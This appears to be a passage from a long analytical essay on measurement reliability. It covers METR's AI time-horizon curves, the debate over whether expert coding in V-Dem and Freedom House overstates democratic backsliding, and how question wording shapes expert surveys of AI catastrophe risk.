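In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that had made all the curves too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Barry also tried counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly. With those failures included, the fitted curve is therefore shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length.

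V-Dem's electoral index can't behave this way, because an improvement in any component always raises it. METR could mostly avoid the problem by using the same slope, β, for all models, so that extra successes would raise α instead. In Barry's tests, this version also best predicted results on task families left out of the calculation.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of these results still fell within METR's published intervals, so the choice of curve adds little uncertainty beyond what METR had already acknowledged.

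### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the equation with a curve that could rise faster in some places than in others. In one version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results.

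The assumption holds fairly well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a simplified example, if difficulty rose a quarter as fast per doubling inside this range as outside it, an improvement that would normally double the horizon would multiply it by 16, from 2 minutes to 32.

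Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking whether a time horizon is meaningful:

- The *time-to-difficulty conversion plot* shows each task as a point, with human time on one axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the other. If the fitted curve is steep compared with the scatter of the points, human time predicts difficulty well.
- The *conditional success plot* has a line for each of several task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing the chance of success for successive AI models. Lines that run close together mean that the difference in length tells us little. The lines for 4 and 15 minutes are an example.

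These plots would be useful for any future test that measures AI against human time. They cannot detect every problem, because Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing for every task. Both plots also use the same statistical model, so neither is an independent check on the other.

The new method predicted results on unseen task families better than the version with a single β, at least in its point estimates. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of current capability.

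Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from its α, without converting it into human time. After they shifted and rescaled the scores to fit, these matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of the human time it is supposed to show.

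### Neither scale has equal steps

Lewis argues that no correction of this sort can show how fast AI capability is growing, because neither the ECI nor the time horizon is an interval scale of capability.

The size of a step on the ECI depends on the S-shaped curve that converts capability into benchmark scores. On that curve, a rise in score from 50% to 73% is the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first gain would be about one and a half times the second. Epoch AI found that a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve would change the details more than the overall picture.

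Lewis's objection to the time horizon is that the time a person needs for a task tends to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might take an hour to solve an exam problem that would take an ordinary adult months of study, but few would say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time is exponential in difficulty, the horizon of an AI model that improves at a steady rate will grow exponentially. On METR's suite, solving another 6% of the tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A model that goes from solving 50% of the tasks to 62% has therefore roughly quadrupled its horizon, and we can't tell from the data whether the 12-point rise or the quadrupling better describes its gain in capability.

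Taking hours literally also implies, oddly, that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Lewis's objection also applies to Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores. A one-point gain changes the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task, so the scores have equal steps in that sense. But they measure success on METR's tasks, which is still different from being a capable engineer or researcher.

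The objection doesn't apply to every use of the chart. Forecasting when AI will complete half of all software tasks that take people a month doesn't require a scale of capability. The forecast's accuracy does depend on whether the estimates of how long tasks take people are right and whether future tasks resemble present ones.

### Tests written for the current models

Lewis also argues that people design benchmarks around the AI models of the day. Kwa similarly says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. If benchmark designers switch to different kinds of tasks as models change, the measured rate of progress can change even if the models improve steadily.

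Both indicators appear to speed up in 2024, at about the time the first reasoning models came out and researchers published many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis calculates that the benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar break between the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks.

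Longer tasks can magnify small differences between models because they require many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look slow on single-step tasks and fast on long ones, and the trend would bend upwards when the best models moved from single-step tasks to long ones.

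Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". It does explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when Barry removed its failures on short tasks, since one curve has to fit two sets of tasks that separate models to different degrees. But the break between the two sets could cause only one bend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By 2025 the best models had long since mastered the shortest tasks, so a further speedup would need another cause. (Each year's figure rests on a small number of leading models, so some of the difference could be chance.)

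### Is the trend more reliable than the values?

Kwa defends the time horizon mainly by arguing that the paper was meant to estimate how fast horizons grow, and that the exact value for any one model is not the important result. Horizons have grown by a factor of thousands, so an error that would ruin a comparison between two current models hardly affects the estimate of growth.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since errors that moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, a forecast of when AI will reach a given horizon would be off by about eight months, which is tolerable for a forecast several years ahead.

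The defence is weaker for the recent trend. If METR's times were correct for short tasks but double the true times for the longest ones, one of the about 13 doublings in a 10,000-fold increase in task length would be false, and the true doubling time would be only 8% longer than the measured one. But if the measured horizon rose from 1 hour to 16 in 14.4 months, the same error would mean that the true horizon rose from 1 hour to 8. The doubling time would then be 4.8 months instead of 3.6, a third longer. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised this concern, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the results the other way by making METR's times for those tasks too short.

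A good fit to past data also doesn't show which forecast is right. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. Even simple exponentials soon diverge if their doubling times differ. Starting from 12 hours, a horizon that doubles every four months would exceed 6,000 hours after three years, while one that doubles every seven months would reach about 420.

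Some defenders of the chart point out that horizons also grow exponentially in other fields. Nathan Witkin, who criticised the chart in Transformer, replies that those estimates have many of the same faults. Often nobody timed people doing the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. As with democracy indices that share a source, agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it appears.

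So the defence succeeds for the long-run trend. We can be confident that time horizons on tasks like METR's have grown exponentially for years, but much less confident about the current doubling time, which matters most for forecasts.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same rate earlier in 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

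The new rate changes the forecasts considerably. The original paper's trend implied that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in about 2030. Reaching that from 27 hours takes 2.6 more doublings. AI would get there around September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if each takes seven.

However, if time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 68 hours by November, rather than 27. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and METR has changed the tasks since then, so the two estimates don't give a reliable trend. The 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast of 24 hours, which had a likely range of 15 to 40.

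METR also tested work that requires judgment, and the results were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

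These results can't go on the time-horizon chart as they stand, because the equation requires a clear pass or fail for each attempt. Researchers could set a pass mark for an evaluation design, but the horizon would then depend on how strict that mark was. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

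## Expert coding and the dispute over democratic backsliding

No program can judge whether an election was fair, so V-Dem relies on *expert coding*, in which specialists score cases by answering set questions. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) suggested that these experts may have become stricter in recent years. If so, part of the *democratic backsliding* (decline in the quality of democracy) that the main indices report would come from changes in the raters rather than in governments. Several teams, including some from V-Dem, then tested this suggestion.

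### How V-Dem turns judgments into scores

V-Dem's experts, usually about five for each country and year, work independently. Among other things, they rate how free people were from political killings by the state, from 0 for systematic killings that top leaders typically approve to 4 for none. A 2 means that killings happen occasionally, and a 3 means a few isolated cases. Experts may disagree about the facts, since governments hide such killings. Even when they agree on the facts, they may disagree about where "occasionally" ends and "a few isolated cases" begins.

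*Differential item functioning* occurs when two raters see the same underlying value but systematically give different answers. Suppose freedom from political killings lies on a continuous scale where 0 is the world average. A lenient expert and a strict one both see exactly where each country lies but divide the scale differently.

| Answer | Lenient expert | Strict expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
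| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 4 | Above 1 | Above 1.5 |

Country A lies at 0.2 and country B at 0.4, so the lenient expert gives both a 3 and the strict expert gives both a 2. If A has only lenient experts and B has only strict ones, a plain average gives A a 3 and B a 2, although B is freer. The average can also change when nothing in the country has changed. If A starts with one expert of each kind and a second strict expert replaces the lenient one, A's average drops from 2.5 to 2.

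Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how V-Dem corrects for this. Their model, a form of item response theory, treats the country's true position *z* as a latent variable. For each expert it estimates the thresholds between answers and the typical size of the expert's random errors, σ. The chance that an expert gives answer *k* is

Φ((upper threshold − *z*) / σ) − Φ((lower threshold − *z*) / σ),

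where the thresholds are that expert's limits for answer *k*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The lenient expert's limits for a 3 are 0 and 1. For a country at 0.5, this expert will answer 3 about 68% of the time if σ is 0.5, but only 20% of the time if σ is 2.

The model gives more weight to experts with small errors. It can estimate those errors only from how well an expert's ratings fit with everyone else's, so an expert who is right when the others are wrong will lose influence.

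If five experts give a northern European country a 4 every year for fifty years, they have probably made one judgment about the whole period rather than fifty separate ones. The model therefore treats any stretch in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. This lowers the experts' estimated reliability and widens the uncertainty intervals, compared with counting each year separately. The intervals also widen when experts disagree or when few of them rate a country.

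### Comparing experts who rate different countries

Experts on the same country usually rate the same decades, so the model can be used to estimate which of them are stricter. But most experts rate only one country. If everyone who rates Denmark is strict and everyone who rates Peru is lenient, the difference can't be detected from their ratings.

V-Dem therefore recruits *bridge coders*, who also rate a second country over a long period, and *lateral coders*, who rate several other countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional countries that all raters can score. A vignette might describe a country where police killed two opposition activists and the government then prosecuted the officers. If one expert gives it a 3 and another a 2, the difference probably comes from how they use the scale, because both have read the same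 facts. The model can adjust for that difference when the same experts rate real countries. Close to 80% of returning experts have often answered the vignettes, and V-Dem rewrites those that experts rank inconsistently.

The correction is weak where such links are scarce. The model starts from the experts' average rating and moves away from it only as far as the data justify. Pemstein and colleagues chose this starting point because the usual one, which assumes that every country is average until the data show otherwise, gave odd results. It lowered the Netherlands' estimate for 2013 and 2014, the only period in which every expert agreed that the country had no political killings. But starting from the experts' average also keeps its distortions when there is too little information to remove them. The team acknowledges that some scores may not be comparable across countries.

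A change in standards that all experts share is a harder problem. The model gives each expert one set of thresholds for all years. If every expert on a country became half a unit stricter after 2015, the ratings would look the same as if the country had become half a unit worse. Having the same experts rate the same vignettes again years later could help, because the fictional countries would not have changed. However, a model with fixed thresholds would not use that information.

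V-Dem's own data show that experts' standards can depend on the period they have in mind. Its historical experts, who mainly rate the years before 1900, also rated 1900 to 1920, and many scored those years higher than the experts on the modern period did. They were probably comparing the early twentieth century with a less democratic past. V-Dem can correct for this because two groups rated the same years, but it has no such comparison group if all experts' standards change together.

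### Little and Meng's objective indicators

Little and Meng looked for signs of backsliding in facts that can be established with little judgment. They call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the necessary information would reach the same conclusion. Many undemocratic acts, such as banning opposition parties or putting loyalists in charge of elections, are meant to keep leaders in office. If these acts had become more common and were working, ruling parties should be losing elections less often.

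| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Ruling parties losing elections | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of votes or seats | Mostly falling since 1980 |
| Multiparty competition (0 to 1) | Up from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | Flat or slightly rising in recent decades |
| Attempts to evade term limits | 60 attempts in 234 cases from 2000 to 2018, with no clear trend |
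| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Murders of journalists | Falling since about 2008 |

They also averaged twelve indicators, mostly about elections, into a single index. This index generally kept rising slowly after 2000 and in 2020 was close to its highest level, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages fell modestly. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

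Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap, and both could be true. The first is coder bias. News and academic articles about backsliding have multiplied, so experts may notice more abuses than they used to, or judge the same abuse more harshly. In a simple formal model, the change in the average score equals the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias. The second explanation is that leaders have turned to subtler methods, which experts can recognise but election statistics don't capture.

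Little and Meng think that bias probably explains at least part of the gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more. This argument has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. Suppose that ruling parties would have lost 30% of fair elections in 2000 but 40% in 2020, because voters had become less satisfied with them. If manipulation saved a quarter of the parties that would have lost in 2020, ruling parties would still lose 30% of elections. The rate of losses would be flat even though elections had become less fair. Little and Meng knew of no evidence that governments had become less popular, but a flat rate cannot rule it out.

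### Judgments hidden in the facts

Replying for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) showed that the objective index gives China a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017. V-Dem's electoral index gave China 0.10 in 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. China's objective score used only four indicators, and it fell to 0.75 when the country abolished term limits in 2018. Turkey's highest objective score, 0.95, was for 1980, the year of a military coup.

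Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they had built the index to summarise world trends and had warned against using it to rate countries. This is a reasonable defence for errors that are constant over time. If China's score is too high by the same amount every year, the trend is unaffected.

It protects less well against indicators that are too easy to satisfy. One scale in the index gives a country full marks for legislative competition as long as its largest party has less than 75% of the seats. A government that used to win 55% of the seats fairly and now wins 70% through intimidation would keep full marks. An average of such indicators can stay flat while many elections become worse.

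The data also lacked at least a quarter of the indicators in 43% of country-years, and Knutsen and colleagues found that gaps were more common where V-Dem recorded a decline. The objective average may therefore leave out some of the countries where democracy was deteriorating. Little and Meng replied that the gaps often occur in dictatorships that hold no elections, and that future studies should analyse such countries separately.

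Knutsen and colleagues also argue that "objective" data involve hidden judgments. When two people coded a sample of the same cases for an election dataset, one of Little and Meng's main sources, they agreed 83% of the time on average, with a range of 58% to 98% depending on the question. Agreement also doesn't guarantee validity. Everyone could agree on which countries have "democratic" in their official names, but that measure would count North Korea as a democracy.

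Little and Meng point out that V-Dem's codebook separates factual variables from expert-rated ones, and that its model assumes random error only in the expert ratings. They are right that the distinction is useful, though it is one of degree. People may disagree about who counts as the ruling party's candidate, but their standards for that have less room to tighten over time than their standards for a "free and fair" election.

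### Looking for pessimistic experts

Knutsen and colleagues reasoned that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores would have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and did not change significantly in more than 100. Scores for freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, while scores for vote buying were among the least likely to fall. This pattern fits both the idea that leaders now put pressure on their critics rather than tamper with ballots and the rise in jailed journalists that Little and Meng found.

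But this doesn't rule out a small shift in coders' standards. The average electoral score of 167 countries fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022, a drop of 0.037. A drop of 0.2 in each of 31 countries would lower the average by that amount, but so would a drop of 0.037 in every country, which would be too small to count as significant in most of them. Growing pessimism among coders therefore can't explain the 32 clear declines, but it could explain part of the fall in the average.

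Experts can revise their old scores, and some might have lowered them if they had become more pessimistic. As another test, Knutsen and colleagues therefore compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data for the 23 expert-rated questions in the electoral index. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any of the questions, and those who had were not systematically more negative.

The rarity of revisions is weaker evidence against the bias that Little and Meng suspect than it seems, because it is compatible with both that bias and steady standards. Stricter standards create a false decline when experts apply them to new years and leave their old scores alone. An expert who lowered all the old scores to match the new standard would remove that decline.

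The team also checked whether yearly changes had become more alike across countries, as they might if a common mood drove the scores. If anything, they had become less alike. Again, though, a shift of 0.037 over ten years would be less than 0.004 a year, which would be hard to notice among the real changes.

V-Dem might also attract unusually pessimistic experts. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, using surveys by Bright Line Watch, a group that asks political scientists at US universities how well democracy is working. In October 2022, experts who spent more time in the online debate were not clearly more negative. The average rating of American democracy, out of 100, was 65 among those who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it without regularly posting about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy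 at least once a week.

In 2023 the group asked 544 experts about V-Dem, including 44 who had coded for it. Experts whom V-Dem had invited to take part rated 12 of 13 countries higher on average than the rest did. Those who had taken part, or were willing to, rated all 13 higher than those who were unwilling. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but their direction is the opposite of what we would expect if pessimists were more likely to become coders. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024) notes that most Freedom House analysts are outside the United States, where talk of democratic crisis might have been most influential.

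These comparisons show that V-Dem's experts are probably no gloomier than their colleagues. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons don't show whether the whole profession has become gloomier. Their comparison of experts with the public is also only suggestive. Experts consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than ordinary Americans did, but the public may have been reading the same alarming news.

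### Predicting expert scores from observable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to hold the experts' standards fixed. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as vote shares, turnover and the right to vote. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each index from these facts. They used only training data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. The model estimates the scores that countries would have received in later years if the link between facts and scores had not changed.

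| Average score (0 to 1) | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem electoral index | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| Prediction for V-Dem | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| Prediction for Freedom House | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |

The V-Dem scores and predictions were almost the same until 2012. After that, V-Dem's average fell while the prediction rose until 2017 and then fell slightly. The gap in 2022 was just under 0.05, and most of V-Dem's values lay within the uncertainty of the predictions. The Polity scores, which end in 2018, never differed from their predictions by more than 0.015.

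Freedom House's average fell by 0.060 between 2005 and 2022, while the prediction rose by 0.034. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that a change in method explains the gap. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House increased its analysts from 14 to 23, reworded some questions and began to publish more detailed scores. The new method may be better, but the switch makes Freedom House's scores a poor measure of changes that span those years.

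This test is the most informative because it looks for a change in the relationship between facts and scores. The team also checked that the method could detect real downturns, and it correctly predicted those of the 1920s and 1930s and of the 1970s. But the method can't distinguish a change in experts' standards from a change in leaders' tactics. If leaders have learned since 2000 to weaken the press without greatly affecting election results, predictions based on older data will be too favourable. Weitzel and colleagues argue, as Little and Meng do, that serious restrictions on the press should eventually help the ruling party at the polls, but falling popularity could hide the effect in both cases.

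They conclude that "stasis" describes the world average better than backsliding. Their evidence partly supports V-Dem's critics, even though two members of the team, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, had helped build V-Dem and co-wrote its reply.

### A survey experiment with 334 experts

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) later put the question directly to V-Dem's experts. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses, and Little and Meng commented on the design. About 20% of V-Dem's 2024 experts (334 people) took part, and 88% of them thought that democracy around the world had declined over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country.

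To find out whether one belief caused the other, the researchers varied the order of the questions. About half of the experts had to think about the world before they rated the trend in their own country. Their average rating was 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.11 to 0.02).

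The researchers also asked about restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with world democracy. Experts who had first thought about the world were less positive about restaurants (0.63 compared with 0.71, a significant difference). Marquardt and colleagues infer that thinking about global decline can make experts gloomier in general but doesn't affect their judgment in their own field. The data only weakly support that contrast, because the interval for democracy includes −0.08, the effect found for restaurants, so the two effects may well be equal. Question order is also a mild influence compared with years of news coverage, and most of the experts were already convinced that democracy was in decline.

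The team then compared the experts' beliefs with the scores they had given. For the variables in the liberal democracy index, it calculated how much each expert's rating had changed between 2012 and 2023, with −1 meaning a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. Experts' beliefs about their own country predicted these changes better than their beliefs about the world. In a simulation, experts who were as pessimistic about the world as the real ones recorded a median change of −0.03, and equally optimistic experts recorded 0.04.

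Marquardt and colleagues consider this difference small, and it is small relative to the full scale. But the real experts also recorded an average change of only −0.03. The participants' average view of the world trend was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change, and each full point higher on that scale went with a recorded change 0.09 higher. Experts with a neutral view would thus have recorded changes about 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.03 higher, or almost no decline on average.

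This doesn't prove that pessimism lowered the scores, because the same correlation would appear if experts who see democracy weakening at home conclude that it is weakening elsewhere, as they may. Still, the decline is so small that pessimism is a more plausible explanation than the survey's conclusion suggests.

### What the two sides still dispute

Little and Meng note that no reply disputed their central finding that electoral competition had not declined worldwide. They accept that backsliding happened in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela. The remaining dispute is over whether a small fall in the world average is real. They commend the tests for expert bias but point out that none published by then had directly tested whether experts' standards changed over time. They also argue that anyone who sees a broad decline should explain why it doesn't keep leaders in power longer. One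 possible explanation they mention is that voters punish leaders who attack democracy.

V-Dem's clear declines in individual countries are too large and too uneven to come from a general change in coders' mood. A world average that moves by a few hundredths in a decade is much less trustworthy, because a slight change in coders' standards could have the same effect and none of the tests could rule that out. Freedom House's long-run trend deserves the most caution. The index scores examined in the 2024 exchange end in 2022 at the latest, so they don't cover later changes such as the fall in the US electoral score from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025. A shared drift of 0.04 in ten years would explain little of that one-year drop.

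Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, argues that the two sides were partly talking about different kinds of objectivity. Raters can be objective by being detached, methods by being reliable, and measures by representing their subject accurately. Little and Meng's doubts begin with the raters, while V-Dem's answer is largely about its methods, such as vignettes and the statistical model. Neither establishes that an index measures democracy accurately, since people disagree about what democracy is.

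Crasnow proposes to judge measures by how well they cohere with the rest of scientific practice, and compares this to the history of the thermometer. Scientists started from the sensation of heat, built instruments that roughly agreed with it and later used the instruments to correct it. Democracy research could similarly start from imperfect expert judgments and improve them step by step. This describes V-Dem's work quite well, but expert ratings, unlike thermometer readings, can be affected by the outlook of the people making them, so coherence is not enough to settle a dispute about shared bias. If experts, journalists and the scholars who use the index all adopt the same pessimistic outlook, their views will cohere too.

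A better test would use a statistical model that allows experts' standards to change and estimates the change from facts that don't depend on those standards. Little and Meng recommend work in this direction, along with more objective data on civil liberties. Having experts rate the same vignettes every few years would be another way to estimate the change, and could also show whether panels that grade AI companies keep their standards steady.

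### The open data behind the dispute

Most of these tests would have been impossible if V-Dem had published only its final scores. Its codebook gives the exact wording of each question and states whether staff or outside experts answer it, so critics could separate facts from judgments. It also publishes *coder-level data*, which are each expert's original ratings, listed under an anonymous number. Marquardt and colleagues used those numbers to link survey answers to ratings. Knutsen and colleagues used V-Dem's uncertainty intervals to separate 43 clear changes from more than 100 unclear ones.

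V-Dem updates its scores for past years, so researchers need dated versions to see what the experts changed. The test for revised scores required both the 2019 and the 2023 release, and would have been impossible if the newer data had overwritten the older. The critics Little and Meng also published their data, which allowed their opponents to find the gaps and the strange scores for China and Turkey.

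Freedom House's method allows fewer such checks because its analysts meet to agree on a country's scores. Without separate ratings, outsiders can't tell how much the analysts disagreed beforehand or whether some were consistently stricter.

V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous because some governments might punish them for unfavourable ratings. Outsiders can see that an expert lowered a score from 3 to 2, but they can't ask the expert which event led to the change. V-Dem could reduce this problem by asking experts to briefly explain each rating change and publishing the explanations that wouldn't reveal who wrote them.

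Little and Meng focused their criticism on V-Dem partly because it was so transparent. A less open index might have received less criticism because critics had less to examine, so counting known faults is a poor way to compare indices that publish different amounts of data.

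## Expert surveys and grades of AI risk

V-Dem's experts judge past events, such as elections and arrests. Experts on AI risk have a harder job because they estimate the chance of events that may never happen, or grade company practices that outsiders can see only in part. The best-known results are survey estimates of the probability of a catastrophe or of very advanced AI by some date, and the letter grades that reviewers give AI companies for safety.

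### How the wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in early 2024 and reports an October 2023 survey, one of the largest of AI researchers. The survey invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. They gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2047. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The forecast dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the survey is still good evidence of how much question wording affects answers.

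Another group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two groups' dates should be close, but this group's date was 2116, 69 years later than the other's. Grace and colleagues don't know why. This group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

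The format of the question mattered too. People who named the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave the chance for certain fixed years implied 34 years. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still meaningful because the researchers kept the wording the same, but someone who compared surveys with different wording could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

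Of respondents, 47% gave at least a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI, 51% did. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, but different people answered the two questions and the four-point gap could be chance. Estimates of very small probabilities are especially unstable. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

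### Different catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run two large projects on such questions. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people who did very well in earlier forecasting contests. Since 2025 it has surveyed a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, which then had 339 experts. The table compares the median answers from both projects with those of Grace and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

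| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

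Experts gave the 3% and 10% estimates, four years apart, in response to different questions, so the increase does not show that their estimate of the risk rose. The later question was about a less extreme event and assumed that by 2030 AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. An overall figure also requires the probability of such rapid progress. Someone who considers it 20% likely, and treats everything else as slow progress, would put the risk at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. At 60%, the result would be 6.8%.

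The panel's question about rapid progress was confusing. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it. But titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The two numbers can differ. For example, an expert who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should estimate a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. The institute corrected its report. It had asked about the panel's vote because it can score that forecast, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. But at least one forecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody knows exactly what the 23% measures.

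The word "catastrophe" causes similar problems. *Prioritizing risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". If each of the 18 risks had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. The institute's panel estimated the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, which is near the bottom of the range from 10% to 85%, even though the panel's threshold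 was 50 deaths rather than a million.

The two results are therefore consistent only if the risks overlap heavily or the intangible harms account for most of the difference. The participants may also have differed. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its 272 participants included risk practitioners from financial firms and staff of government AI safety institutes. These people may take a wider view of harm than forecasters do.

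### Who answers, and who answers again

With a 15% response rate, selection bias could be large. Among respondents, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the figure for all invited researchers would be 23%. Grace and colleagues found little sign of such a bias. They paid participants and revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists did not dominate the sample.

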